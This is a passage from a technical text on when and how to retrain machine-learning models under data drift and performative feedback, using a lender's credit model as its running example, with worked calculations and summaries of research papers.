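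The CARA algorithm uses historical data to find the threshold that would have given the lowest total of retraining costs and losses from old models, then applies that threshold to new data. On three real data sets, this total was on average 6 to 26 per cent above the lowest possible with perfect foresight, compared with 74 to 286 per cent for ADWIN. On electricity price data, even never retraining came within 17 per cent of the lowest possible total.

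This comparison favours CARA because it uses the measure of loss that CARA was built to minimise. The savings also came with some loss of accuracy. On the electricity data, ADWIN retrained 20 times on average and reached 72 per cent accuracy, while CARA retrained between two and three times and reached 68 per cent. Whether those four percentage points justify the extra retraining depends on how serious an error is.

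Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, derive a limit on how often retraining can pay. Let α be the cost of one retraining divided by the cost of getting every case in one period wrong. Let L be the largest difference in error rate, on any one period's data, between models trained one period apart. Over T periods, the best number of retrainings is at most

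T − √(α/L).

Suppose the lender plans ten months ahead (T = 10), each extra month of data changes the error rate by at most one percentage point (L = 0.01), and a retraining costs as much as one month of wrong decisions (α = 1). The limit is then 10 − 10 = 0, so the lender should keep its current model. The limit is loose, because a single retraining in this example could save at most 0.3 on the same scale as α and so would not be worth its cost even at α = 0.4.

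Regol and colleagues also forecast the errors of models that have not been trained yet. They fit a small regression to the errors of past models at different ages, and retrain if a pessimistic forecast of total cost is lower with retraining than without it. This method had the lowest cost on six of their seven data sets, and CARA did slightly better on the seventh. When retraining was expensive, the method's cost on electricity data was nearly the same as with perfect foresight. When retraining was cheap, the method retrained too rarely, 2.5 times on average. Perfect foresight would have led to 5.6 retrainings and raised accuracy from 75 to 83 per cent.

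### How much past data to use

Sliding-window retraining uses only the most recent data. A short window keeps the data current but leaves fewer cases, which makes the estimates noisier. The best length depends on how fast the relation between inputs and outcomes is changing.

Suppose the lender wants to estimate the default rate of one group of borrowers. The group takes out n loans a month, and its default rate rises by d a month. A window of m months has an average age of m/2, so the estimate is too low by about dm/2. If σ² is the variance of a single outcome, sampling noise adds a variance of σ²/(nm). The expected squared error is therefore

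(dm/2)² + σ²/(nm),

which is lowest when m³ = 2σ²/(nd²).

If there are 100 loans a month and the default rate is near 10 per cent (so σ² is about 0.09) and rising by 0.2 percentage points a month, the best window is a little under 8 months.

| Window | Error from old data | Error from sampling | Typical total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 0.2 points | 2.1 points | 2.1 points |
| 8 months | 0.8 points | 1.1 points | 1.3 points |
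| 24 months | 2.4 points | 0.6 points | 2.5 points |

Halving the speed of drift would lengthen the best window by about 60 per cent, to 12 months. At the original speed, ten times as many loans would shorten it to between 3 and 4 months. Large lenders can therefore discard old data sooner than small ones.

The calculation assumes steady concept drift. After an abrupt change, the best window begins at the change, although the lender may have very few loans made since then. When conditions recur, as they do with the seasons, data from the same season last year can be more useful than data from last month. Some systems therefore keep several old models and switch to whichever currently fits best.

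When only the inputs have shifted, old outcomes remain valid, and discarding them can reduce accuracy. Mahadevan and Mathioudakis simulated this by keeping the relation between features and outcome fixed while the features of the training data kept shifting. The cases to be predicted stayed in one small region of the feature space. A model that was never retrained was right almost every time. When the drift detector ADWIN triggered about 32 retrainings, accuracy fell to 93 per cent, and when another detector triggered about 22, it fell to 85 per cent. Each retraining used only the latest batch of data, which probably contained few cases like the ones the model had to predict.

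A lender that is unsure which kind of shift it faces can backtest several training windows. It holds out the newest month of labelled loans, then trains one model on the six months before it, another on the two years before it and a third on all earlier labelled loans. It tests all three on the held-out month. Repeating the test on several past months makes it less likely that one unusual month determines the choice of window.

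### A fresh fit or continued training

A fresh fit starts from new parameters, while continued training adjusts the existing ones as new cases arrive. For a logistic regression, each new outcome y changes the parameters by

θ ← θ − η(p − y)x,

where p is the predicted probability and η is the step size. If the model estimates only a single rate p directly, the corresponding update is p ← p + η(y − p). An outcome from k cases ago then has weight η(1 − η)^k, so older outcomes gradually lose influence. With η = 0.01, the estimate is based mostly on the last few hundred cases. With η = 1/t at the t-th case, it is the plain average of all past outcomes and responds more and more slowly to change. The choice of step size is thus also a choice of data window.

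Online advertising suits continued training because clicks provide labels quickly and in huge numbers. *Practical Lessons from Predicting Clicks on Ads at Facebook* (2014) reports over 750 million daily users and a million advertisers. *Ad Click Prediction* (2013), by McMahan, Holt and colleagues at Google, describes a logistic regression with billions of coefficients that learned from a stream of clicks and used each training example only once. Each feature had its own step size, which shrank as the model trained on more examples containing that feature. This reduced their measure of ranking error by 11.2 per cent compared with a single step size for all features, and they considered even 1 per cent a large gain. However, the smaller steps also make the model slower to adjust to a change in a common feature.

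In *Monolith*, Liu, Zou and colleagues (2022) describe a recommendation system at ByteDance that trains while in use. They argue that common software frameworks separate training from deployment so completely that a model can't learn from customers' feedback in real time. Their system deletes stored information about items after a while to save memory, and it gives up some reliability to learn faster.

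When to retrain can matter much less if a model keeps training on new cases. When Dasari's models learned from every case, they reached 77.4 per cent accuracy on the simulated data after the change without being retrained from scratch, and between 77.1 and 77.2 per cent under the three retraining policies. On the loan data, scheduled retraining lowered accuracy from 71.5 to 70.2 per cent, because the new models were fitted to a small store of recent cases and lost what the old ones had learned. The models were linear and the labels arrived immediately, so the result may not hold for large neural networks or for loans whose outcomes are known only after twelve months.

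A model that changes with every case is also hard to check before release. Faulty records, such as monthly incomes entered as annual ones, affect the parameters before anyone notices. A lender that trains continuously can save a copy of the model every day, test it, and release only copies that pass. The lender still needs to retrain from scratch when it adds features or changes the type of model.

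### Waiting for late labels

The lender could train on recent loans without waiting a year for their outcomes by counting every borrower who has not yet defaulted as a repayer, but this makes recent loans look too safe. If half of all defaults occur in the first six months, a group with a 10 per cent default rate will show only 5 per cent at that point. The model would then recommend lending more to the kinds of people who have recently applied.

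One solution is to train the model on an early label, such as a missed payment within three months, and use older loans to estimate how often an early missed payment leads to default. This makes the new model nine months more current, but only if early missed payments still lead to default as often as they did before. A temporary payment holiday, for example, would hide early problems without preventing later defaults.

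Advertisers face the same problem over hours or days, because someone may click on an ad well after seeing it. They can record every ad as unclicked at first and add a second, positive record if a click arrives. If the true click rate is p, then N ads produce N negative records and pN positive ones. The share of positive records is b = p/(1 + p), so the true rate is p = b/(1 − b). For example, a true click rate of 10 per cent appears as 9.1 per cent in the records.

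Twitter's *Improving engagement on digital ads with delayed feedback* (2019) compares ordinary training with four methods that account for late clicks. The best method raised relative cross-entropy, a score for the accuracy of predicted probabilities, from 7.81 to 13.58. A measure of how well the model ranked ads rose only from 0.587 to 0.593. So the main benefit was more accurate probabilities, which matter to a lender that compares each score with a fixed threshold.

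### Comparing the new model with the old

The lender should test the new model on loans more recent than its training data. If the lender sets aside random loans from the whole period, the training and test data will share the same economic conditions, and the test will show little about how the model performs when those conditions change. After a model passes, the lender can refit it with the newest month included, using the same settings. The refitted model is more current, but it has not been tested on later loans.

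The old and new models should score the same cases, so that cases both get right or both get wrong cancel out instead of adding noise to the comparison. Suppose the old model makes 160 errors on 2,000 loans and the new one makes 140. Only the new model is right on 40 loans, and only the old one is right on 20. The new model's error rate is one percentage point lower, with a standard error of about 0.4 points, so the improvement is probably real. If each model had been tested on a separate sample of 2,000 loans, the standard error would have been about 0.8 points, and the same difference could easily have been due to chance.

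Passing this test isn't enough for release. For *Operationalizing Machine Learning*, Shankar, Garcia and colleagues (2022) interviewed 18 engineers who work on applications such as chatbots, autonomous vehicles and finance. The paper describes evaluation as continuing through several stages of deployment. A later paper about such interviews, *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* (2024), takes its title from an engineer's remark.

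A lender could start with a shadow test, in which the new model scores every live application while the old one still makes the decisions. This reveals missing inputs, slow responses and unexpected changes in how many people would get a loan. Staff can also examine the applications on which the two models disagree. The test can't show how applicants would respond to the new model, because that model doesn't affect them yet.

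Next, the lender could use the new model for a randomly chosen 5 per cent of applicants. Until defaults appear, the lender has to judge it by approval rates, data errors and early missed payments. If 1,000 people receive loans from each model and about 3 per cent normally miss a payment within three months, the difference between the two groups' missed-payment rates has a standard error of about 0.8 percentage points. The trial could detect a doubling of missed payments, but probably not a rise from 3 to 3.5 per cent.

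The lender should decide before the trial what would make it restore the old model, for example an unexplained change of more than five percentage points in the approval rate. A rollback requires the old parameters, the matching threshold and the code that prepares the features. If the new model came with a changed definition of income, restoring only the old parameters would give the old model the wrong inputs. A rollback does not undo loans the faulty model has already approved, which is a good reason to start with a small share of applicants.

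## Testing whether the model is causing the shift

Suppose the lender releases a new version of its model in January, and by June its credit card customers are leaving more of their credit limits unused. The new version gives better scores for unused credit, so customers may be responding to it. They may also just have more money this year. If the model caused the change, customers are likely to respond to the next version too.

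### Why drift monitors can't answer this

A drift monitor compares June's data with December's. To learn what the new model caused, the lender has to compare June's data with what they would have been under the old model. Statisticians call these two versions of June potential outcomes, and the lender can observe only one of them for each customer. A more sensitive monitor would detect smaller changes, but it still couldn't show what would have happened under the old model.

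The timing of a shift can also mislead. If the lender retrains whenever its monitor raises an alarm, new models will tend to appear while the data are changing, even if no customer has ever reacted to a model.

### A randomised holdout

The strongest test is to keep a random group of customers on the old model when everyone else moves to the new one. Changes in the economy affect both groups alike, so the difference between them estimates the effect of changing the model.

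Suppose 19,000 customers move to the new model and 1,000 stay on the old one as a holdout. By June, average unused credit has risen by 0.30 standard deviations in the first group and by 0.10 in the holdout. The lender attributes the difference of 0.20 to the change of model. The standard error is √(1/19,000 + 1/1,000), or about 0.03, so the plausible range is roughly 0.14 to 0.26. With only 100 customers in the holdout, the range would be 0 to 0.40.

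The lender has to assign people to models at random before they have a chance to respond. If it assigned new applicants when they applied, their features would already be fixed, and both groups would look the same even if every applicant had prepared for the new model. Assignment at that point works only for measuring effects that follow the decision, such as a higher interest rate leading to default. To measure changes in features, the lender needs customers it scores repeatedly, and it has to keep each of them in the same group.

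A test that assigns customers to one of two models should compare everyone assigned, including those who were refused. The two models approve different people, so comparing only approved customers would show a difference even if nobody had changed their behavior in response to the models. Default rates are harder to compare because there is no record of whether refused customers would have defaulted.

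### What biases the comparison

**Spillover between groups.** Held-out customers may hear from friends that the lender now favours unused credit, and respond too. If their response is a quarter as large as the other group's, the 0.20 difference between the groups understates the true effect, which is 0.20/0.75, or about 0.27. Most of the holdout's 0.10 is then a response to the new model. Spillover can also exaggerate an effect. Suppose a navigation app's new model sends half its drivers down a side road, which jams. Those drivers lose time while the held-out drivers have a clearer main road, so the difference between the groups overstates the delay.

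People need time to notice a new model and change their habits. If customers make a fifth of their remaining adjustment each month, only 49 per cent of the response has occurred after three months. A difference of 0.20 at that point would eventually grow to 0.41. The lender should track the difference month by month until it levels off.

If the old model was fairly new, the held-out customers may still be adjusting to it. Suppose this adjustment accounts for 0.06 of their 0.10 shift. The estimate of 0.20 is still right for the effect of replacing the old model with the new one, but the lender's models together caused 0.26 of the 0.30. To measure that total, the lender would need another group whose treatment doesn't depend on any model, such as customers with randomly chosen credit limits.

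The basic theory of performative prediction leaves out the last two problems. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) uses a more realistic version, in which the next round of data depends on the current data as well as the deployed model.

### Releasing the model region by region

When customers talk to each other, the lender can assign whole regions instead of individuals. Suppose it releases the model in four randomly chosen regions in January and in four others in July. By June, unused credit has risen by an average of 0.28 in the first four regions and 0.11 in the others, a difference of 0.17.

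This estimate is less precise than one from a holdout of individuals, because regions also change for local reasons, such as a factory closing. If these local changes have a standard deviation of 0.08, the standard error is 0.08 × √(1/4 + 1/4), or about 0.06, even with a million customers in each region. The July release provides a second test, because the other four regions should then start to catch up if the model caused the difference.

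Customers in the later regions may still read about the new model online and respond early. The first regions may also differ from the rest if the lender chooses them for convenience. Rodemann and colleagues give the example of a company that tries out a routing model in San Francisco before releasing it across the Bay Area. In the worst case they consider, drivers in the pilot make the model's predictions come true, while drivers elsewhere make them wrong, so the model would look accurate in the pilot and then fail in the wider release.

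### Comparing data before and after a release

If the lender has already released the model everywhere, it can only compare the same population before and after the release. In the holdout example, that comparison would attribute the whole 0.30 to the model. Earlier data can improve the estimate. If unused credit had been rising by 0.02 a month for a year before the release, six more months of that trend would explain 0.12 and leave 0.18 to attribute to the model. But this assumes that the trend would have continued without the model.

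Several releases provide better evidence than one, because the economy is unlikely to change at every release date. The evidence is strongest if the lender set the dates in advance, because releases triggered by drift coincide with shifts whether or not the model causes them. A history of successive models can also help the lender estimate how much changing the model's parameters shifts the data.

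### Checking which features moved

The weakest test needs no comparison group. The lender lists the features that moved and checks whether people can change them and whether they moved in the direction the model rewards. Suppose it finds this:

| Feature | Change | Can customers change it? | Effect of an increase on the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unused credit | +0.30 | Yes | Better |
| Recent credit applications | −0.15 | Yes | Worse |
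| Savings | +0.02 | Yes | Not used |
| Age | +0.01 | No | Better |

This pattern suggests that customers were responding to the model. If they had simply become richer, their savings would probably have risen too.

The lender can also look at whose features changed. *Performative Power* (Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) analyses a model in which people change their features only if the benefit is worth the cost, and then only as much as they need to. Under that model, the changes should be concentrated among people who were just short of the threshold for a better decision. Real responses are often less abrupt than such models imply, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner note, so the pattern may be less clear in practice.

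This test can be wrong in both directions. A strong economy can also lead people to pay down their cards and apply for less credit. And a model can shift features that nobody controls, for example when older people stop applying because it often refuses them. The test is most useful for deciding what to measure in a holdout.

### Performative power

Hardt and colleagues propose a general measure of how far a firm can move people's data, which they call performative power:

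P = sup_{f ∈ F} (1/|U|) Σ_{u ∈ U} E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))].

Here U is a set of people, z(u) is person u's data now, and z_f(u) is what that data would be if the firm deployed model f. The investigator chooses how to measure the distance between z(u) and z_f(u). The formula averages this distance over everyone in U and takes the largest average that any model in the set F could produce (the supremum, written sup).

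The effect of any single model in F is therefore a lower bound on P. If the holdout estimate is unbiased, the lender's power over unused credit is at least 0.20 standard deviations. Even this one model's effect may be larger than 0.20, because opposite movements cancel in an average. If half the customers raised their unused credit by 0.6 standard deviations and half lowered it by 0.2, the average would rise by 0.20, but the average distance moved would be 0.40.

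Power also depends on people's alternatives. In a simplified market that Hardt and colleagues analyse, a monopoly can have considerable power, good outside options reduce it, and two competing firms with identical services have none at equilibrium. A small lender might therefore find that its own model hardly changes anyone's behaviour. But if many lenders use the same credit score, that score could change behaviour a great deal without any one lender's holdout test revealing it, because held-out customers would still face the score at other lenders.

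Firms and regulators can sometimes find a lower bound without running an experiment. Hardt and colleagues use a 2015 study of search advertising by Narayanan and Kalyanam, which relied on cases where a small difference in score decided whether an advertisement appeared first or second. Advertisements in second place got about 0.023 clicks per showing, and appearing first added 0.0048, an increase of 21 per cent. A lender could likewise compare applicants just above and just below its threshold, who are nearly alike apart from the decision they get. This would show how the decision affects them afterwards, but not how they had prepared for the model.

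### An experiment on search rankings

In 2017 the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion for favouring its own shopping service in search results and demoting its rivals. Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, measured how much such ranking changes can redirect clicks. They had no access to Google's algorithm, so they built a browser extension that rearranged the results page before the user saw it.

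For each search, the extension chose at random between the normal page and several altered versions. Some swapped two of the top three results, and others hid advertisements or shopping boxes. A repeated search got the same version. The changes took about 40 milliseconds, too short for users to notice. Between September 2023 and January 2024, 85 participants produced 45,625 usable clicks, nearly 99 per cent of them on Google. The researchers discarded each person's first four days in case taking part had changed their behaviour.

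When the extension moved the first result down one place, its share of clicks fell from 43 to 24 per cent. These are the losses relative to the clicks it would otherwise have received on Google:

| Change to the page | Clicks lost by the first result |
|---|---|
| Moved down one place | 44% |
| Moved down two places | More than 50% |
| Shopping box added | 23% |
| Advertisements and shopping box added | 44% |
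| Moved down one place, shopping box added | 53% |
| Moved down one place, advertisements and shopping box added | 66% |

The last four rows cover only searches that normally show a shopping box, which made up 3.2 per cent of the total. The extension could hide content but not add any, so the effect of adding a box comes from comparing normal pages with pages where the extension hid the box.

The result shown first received the most clicks on average, regardless of which result it was. A search engine that ranked results by clicks would therefore tend to confirm its existing order each time it retrained. Google's original order did partly reflect relevance, since its first result got more clicks in the top position than its second or third result did when moved there.

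Mendler-Dünner and colleagues also sketch what this could mean for a price-comparison site. Suppose 80 per cent of its visitors come through Google, 70 per cent of those arrive while the site is in one of the top two places, and the average loss across those two places is 0.8 × 66 per cent. Google could then redirect about 30 per cent of the site's traffic (0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.66). The 70 per cent and the smaller effect in second place are both assumptions.

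The researchers recruited participants personally or by email, so the sample may not represent search users in general. However, the Commission had reported a similar effect in the UK for a drop of two places. The results for Bing are based on only about 600 searches.

The experiment measures immediate responses, on the assumption that a rearranged page does not affect what someone does on their next search. That is plausible for small, unnoticed changes. If a search engine made the same change permanently, users might learn to trust the top result less. *Measurement and applications of position bias in a marketplace search engine* (2022) allows for such adaptation among visitors to Thumbtack, a site for finding professionals. Thumbtack limited its experiment to swapping one pair of neighbouring results per search, because fully random results would have harmed its users and perhaps its reputation.

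### Changing a population and learning from it

A model that changes people's behaviour also changes the data available for learning about them. Rodemann and colleagues study how well a model trained on a sample will work on the wider population when the sample, the population or both may change in response to the model. If m of the n people in the sample change their data in response, the researchers' upper bound on the model's extra error includes a term that grows with m/n. A larger sample reduces ordinary sampling error, but it reduces this term only if a smaller share of the sample responds.

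German employment records illustrate the limit. A job centre predicts who will stay unemployed and offers training to people at high risk. The training should help them find work, which would make the predictions wrong. Of 60,147 people who lost their jobs in 2012, 1,816, or 3.0 per cent, had changed at least one recorded feature within 14 days. With 95 per cent probability, the model's average loss on the original population would exceed its training loss by at most 0.3 nats, a unit of logistic loss. Of this, 0.29 comes from the changes in people's data and 0.01 from sampling. The guarantee is loose, because a model that gave everyone a 50 per cent chance of staying unemployed would have a loss of only 0.69 nats.

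Rodemann and colleagues describe this as only an illustration, because records of past predictions are usually unavailable. Without a holdout, the 3.0 per cent also includes people whose data would have changed anyway, for example because they found a job on their own. In a second exercise, they simulated giving training to between 1 and 50 per cent of 41,585 people and assumed that it always worked. The guarantee became weaker as the job centre trained more people, though that is hardly a reason to help fewer of them.

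The theory also suggests that if nobody knows how people respond to a model, the model fitted before they responded has the strongest worst-case guarantee, though a retrained model may still be more accurate in practice. Later samples, which the model has changed, help estimate how many people will respond after a wider release.

### What each result implies

If the two groups move by the same amount and the estimate is precise, the cause is probably outside the model, and the lender can reweight its data or retrain as usual. Hardt and colleagues prove that ordinary training loses little when P is small. After deployment, the trained model's loss is at most 4LP above that of the best possible model, where L is the most the loss can change per unit of movement in the data. If L is 0.1 and P is 0.02, the gap is at most 0.008. But P covers every model the lender might deploy, and a holdout tests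 only one change, so a minor update that moved nobody doesn't show that a major one would be harmless.

If the range is as wide as 0 to 0.40, the lender needs a larger holdout or more time. It shouldn't treat an unclear result as evidence of no effect.

If features stay the same but default rates differ between the groups, the model's decisions are probably changing the outcomes. The lender should record the interest rate and credit limit each customer received and include them when it predicts default.

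If features differ, the lender should compare default rates among customers in the two groups with the same features and loan terms. Similar rates suggest that customers who left more credit unused really became safer. A higher rate under the new model suggests that some improved their scores without becoming more likely to repay, so unused credit has become a less reliable sign of low risk. In either case, retraining can adjust to the 0.10 shift that would have happened anyway, but the other 0.20 may change again when the lender releases the next version, so it should keep a holdout for that release too.

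## What repeated retraining converges to when the model moves the data

When a lender keeps retraining on data that its own model has changed, the successive models may converge, oscillate, or diverge. Even if they converge, the final model doesn't necessarily have the lowest loss.

### Stable points and optima

The rule that assigns to every possible model θ the distribution D(θ) that its deployment produces is the distribution map. If the lender has deployed θ_t and fits the next model exactly to the resulting data, it gets

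θ_{t+1} = the θ that minimises Risk(θ, D(θ_t)).

Perdomo and colleagues call this procedure repeated risk minimisation. It ends if it reaches a stable point, a model θ_S that is the best fit to the data its own deployment produces:

θ_S = the θ that minimises Risk(θ, D(θ_S)).

The performative risk of a model is its average loss on the data that would result from deploying it, PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(θ)). The model with the lowest performative risk is the performative optimum, θ_O.

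The two definitions compare models on different data. To test for a stable point, the lender holds the data fixed and checks whether any other θ would fit them better. To find the optimum, the lender has to judge each θ on the data that deploying it would produce, most of which the lender has never seen.

A stable point is therefore easy to recognise. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out that the lender only has to fit a new model to current data and see whether the loss improves. The lender has no similar check for the optimum, because current data don't show how another model would do once people had responded to it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, since the data never contradict the model even if a better one exists.

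### A coin that responds to its forecast

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin. A feature X is either 1 or −1, and the model predicts that the outcome Y will be 1 with probability ½ + θX. The true probability is

½ + μX + εθX.

Here μ measures the ordinary relation between feature and outcome, and ε measures how strongly the prediction affects the outcome. Suppose both are 0.2. If the model ignores the feature (θ = 0), cases with X = 1 have the outcome 70 per cent of the time. The outcome happens more often as the model predicts it more confidently.

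With squared loss, the model that best fits any set of data predicts the true probability in those data, so retraining gives θ_{t+1} = 0.2 + 0.2θ_t. Starting from zero, the successive models are 0.2, 0.24 and 0.248, and they approach μ/(1 − ε) = 0.25. At this stable point, the model predicts a 75 per cent chance of the outcome for cases with X = 1, and 75 per cent of those cases have it. The model's risk is 0.1875.

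The performative optimum is μ/(1 − 2ε), or about 0.333, and its risk is 0.1833. This model predicts 83 per cent where only 77 per cent of cases have the outcome. Retraining after deploying it would give 0.267, then 0.253, and further rounds would bring the value back to 0.25.

### Lower loss through more predictable outcomes

It may seem odd that the model with the less accurate probabilities has the lower loss. Tsoy, Kirev and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impact of Performative Risk Minimization for Binary Random Variables*, explain this by splitting the loss in two. If an outcome has probability p and the model predicts q, the expected squared loss is

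(q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The first term is the error in the prediction. The second is the uncertainty in the outcome, which is largest when p is 50 per cent and zero when the outcome is certain. Ordinary training can reduce only the first term, but a model whose predictions affect outcomes can also reduce the second by making outcomes more predictable.

| | Prediction for X = 1 | Actual frequency | Prediction error | Outcome uncertainty | Risk |
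|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable point | 75.0% | 75.0% | 0 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| Optimum | 83.3% | 76.7% | 0.0044 | 0.1789 | 0.1833 |

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call the first way of reducing loss "learning" and the second "steering". On the data from the stable point, the optimum would have a risk of 0.1944, higher than the stable model's. It does better only after deployment, when its exaggerated forecasts have made the outcomes more predictable.

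Steering is contested because squared loss does not measure whether it helps or harms people. Suppose a group of borrowers has a 60 per cent chance of default, and an exaggerated risk score raises their interest rate until 70 per cent default. The uncertainty term falls from 0.24 to 0.21, so the lender's measured accuracy can improve while its customers are worse off.

In the model that Tsoy and colleagues analyse, strong positive feedback leads to extreme forecasts. Suppose patients do better on a drug when they believe in it. Without the forecast's influence, 70 per cent would recover. The actual recovery rate is a weighted average of that figure and the published forecast, with a 30 per cent weight on the forecast. A forecast of 70 per cent would be accurate, but the forecast with the lowest loss is 85 per cent, which raises recovery to 74.5 per cent. If the weight on the forecast is 45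 per cent, the forecast with the lowest loss is 100 per cent, although only 83.5 per cent of patients recover.

The result is different when feedback is negative, as when traffic forecasts send drivers elsewhere. If a forecast has the same 30 per cent influence but in the opposite direction, publishing the old frequency of 70 per cent lowers the outcome to 58 per cent. Publishing the forecast with the lowest loss, about 59 per cent, lowers it only to 61 per cent. So a forecaster who ignores the feedback can change people's behaviour more than one who allows for it.

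Ordinary retraining also changes what happens to people. In the coin example, it raised the frequency of the outcome from 70 to 75 per cent, though nobody intended it to. Some steering is welcome, as when school districts predict which pupils won't graduate so that they can help them do so, making the predictions wrong. But a loss function that measures only accuracy does not reward that help.

### When retraining converges

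Perdomo and colleagues bound the strength of the feedback with a number, ε. They call a distribution map ε-sensitive if changing the parameters by a distance r moves the data by at most εr. They measure how far the data moves by the earth mover's distance, the least average distance that cases would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. If every borrower raises unused credit by 0.1 standard deviations and nothing else changes, the distance is 0.1.

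The result also depends on two properties of the loss function:

- **Strong convexity, γ.** As θ moves away from the minimum, the slope of the loss grows by at least γ per unit of distance. A large γ means a steep-sided bowl with a clear lowest point.
- **Smoothness, β.** If a case moves by one unit, the slope of the loss at any given θ changes by at most β.

"Performative Prediction" proves that if ε < γ/β, retraining converges to a unique stable point from any starting model. Each round multiplies the remaining distance to that point by at most εβ/γ.

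To see why, let θ and φ be any two deployed models, and let G(θ) and G(φ) be the models we get by retraining on the data from each.

1. The two sets of data differ by at most ε‖θ − φ‖, by the definition of sensitivity.
2. On φ's data, the average slope of the loss at G(φ) is zero, because G(φ) is the minimum there. On θ's data, the slope at the same point can therefore be at most βε‖θ − φ‖.
3. The minimum on θ's data is G(θ). The slope grows by at least γ per unit of distance from it, so G(φ) is at most (εβ/γ)‖θ − φ‖ away.

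If εβ/γ is below 1, retraining always brings any two models closer together. By Banach's fixed-point theorem, there is then exactly one model that retraining leaves unchanged, and repeated retraining converges to it. Ten rounds are enough to reduce the distance to that model a thousandfold if εβ/γ is 0.5, compared with 66 rounds if it is 0.9.

When a model predicts a single average with squared loss, γ and β are equal, so the threshold is 1. For the lender whose borrowers defaulted at a rate of 0.10 + 0.2 × score, the sensitivity is 0.2, which is below the threshold, so the score converges to 0.125 with repeated retraining.

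Without some limit on sensitivity, there may be no stable point. Suppose drivers avoid a road whenever an app gives it at least a 50 per cent chance of a jam, and otherwise fill it. If the app predicts 0, the road jams, and retraining changes the prediction to 1. Drivers then stay away, so the next model predicts 0 again. The predictions alternate between 0 and 1 for ever, and each is wrong, with a squared loss of 1. A constant prediction of ½ would have a loss of 0.25.

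The sensitivity here is infinite, because a tiny change in the prediction near ½ flips the outcome. But even very weak feedback can prevent convergence if the loss lacks curvature. Perdomo and colleagues give an example with loss y × θ, where θ is between −1 and 1 and the outcome y is ε × θ. If the deployed θ is slightly positive, y is also positive, and the loss is lowest at θ = −1. Deploying that model makes y negative, so the next model is θ = +1. Retraining then alternates between −1 and +1 however small ε is, even though θ = 0 is a stable point.

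When the theorem's conditions hold, the stable point and the optimum are at most 2Lε/γ apart, where L is the most the loss can change per unit of movement in a case. The difference therefore matters little when feedback is weak, but the lender can count on this only if it knows that ε is small.

### Simulated loan applicants

Perdomo and colleagues tested retraining on 18,357 cases from a public credit data set, about 45 per cent of them defaults. A logistic regression predicted default from 10 features, and simulated applicants could change three of them: how much of their credit they used, how many credit lines they had open and how many property loans they had.

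Each applicant weighed a lower risk score against a penalty that grew with the square of the change in their features. Their best response was to move each of the three features by ε times its coefficient, in the direction that lowered the score. If a feature had a coefficient of 0.5 and ε was 1, every applicant moved it by half a standard deviation. The changes didn't affect anyone's chance of defaulting, so they were all gaming.

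Retraining converged within a few rounds when ε was small and diverged when it was large. In a version with only two features, the models settled close to the optimum when feedback was weak and oscillated when it was strong.

Only one of the tested values of ε, 0.01, met the theorem's condition. The penalty on large coefficients gave a γ of 1,000/18,357, or about 0.054, and β was at least 2, so the theorem guarantees convergence only when ε is below about 0.027. Retraining also converged at some larger values. The guarantee has to cover the worst distribution map with a given sensitivity, and the simulated applicants, who all move by the same amount, are far from that case.

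Real applicants differ in how much they respond, and some become more likely to repay. The simulation therefore supports the general pattern but is little help in estimating the sensitivity at which a real lender's retraining would start to diverge.

### Feedback that changes the spread

If feedback changes only the average outcome, a stable point can also be the optimum. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a model that predicts travel time from the weather. Suppose rain adds 10 minutes to a trip, but each minute of delay the model predicts deters enough drivers to cut the actual delay by a quarter of a minute. A model fitted before anyone saw its forecasts predicts a delay of 10 minutes, and the actual delay falls to 7.5. Successive retrained models predict 7.5, 8.1 and 7.97 minutes, and the predictions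 settle at 8. The forecast is then exactly right, so no other model can have a lower loss.

Feedback can also affect how much outcomes vary. Kabra and Patel (2024) show in *The Limitations of Model Retraining in the Face of Performativity* that the stable point can then be much worse than the optimum. Suppose a lender predicts monthly card spending with a single number θ, in hundreds of dollars, and uses it to set every customer's credit limit. Higher limits raise both the mean of customers' spending, which is 2 + 0.5θ, and its standard deviation, which is 1 + 0.5θ. The loss is half the squared error.

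Retraining always predicts the latest average. Starting from zero it gives 2, 3 and 3.5, and tends to 4.

| | Prediction | Actual average | Standard deviation | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable point | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Optimum | 1 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 2.25 |

In general, the ratio of the risk at the stable point to the lowest possible risk is 1 + σ²/(1 − m)², where m is the effect of the prediction on the average and σ is its effect on the spread. When both are 0.5, the ratio is 2. If m stays at 0.5 and σ is 0.1, the ratio is only 1.04, so whether retraining fails "catastrophically", as Kabra and Patel describe it, depends on the values of m and σ.

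Whether the optimum or the stable point is better also depends on what the lender wants. The optimum underestimates spending by $150 a customer, because low limits keep customers similar and therefore predictable. A lender that needs to know how much its customers will spend would be better off with the stable point.

A penalty on large predictions can make repeated retraining converge to the optimum. If the lender adds λθ²/2 to the loss, each new prediction is the latest average divided by 1 + λ. With λ = 1.5, the predictions are 0.8, 0.96 and 0.992, approaching the optimum of 1. But the right penalty depends on the base average, the base spread and the strength of both kinds of feedback, none of which the lender knows beforehand. Kabra and Patel suggest estimating some of these quantities from the data but leave a practical method to later work.

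They also examine what happens when each round uses a limited sample. Suppose feedback affects only the average, each round uses N cases, and the standard deviation is s. After many rounds, the expected squared distance from the stable point is

s² / (N(1 − m²)).

Further rounds of retraining don't reduce the error, because each new sample brings new noise. With s = 1, N = 100 and m = 0.5, the typical error is 0.115, compared with 0.1 if there were no feedback. With m = 0.9 it rises to 0.23, because feedback carries more of each round's noise into the next round's data.

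For a lender with 100,000 cases in each round, this permanent error would be negligible. A smaller lender could collect more cases each round, or penalise changes from the previous model with a weight that grows by one each round. The growing penalty makes each update smaller, so the noise averages out. But a model that changes less each round also adapts more slowly to changes in the economy, so the penalty is suitable only when nothing but the model changes the data.

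### Strong feedback and a stable signal

The convergence theorem helps little when the model's influence is large. For example, a video platform that shows people what it expects them to watch may affect their viewing more than video quality does. In *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, Hardt (2026) asks what retraining does in such cases.

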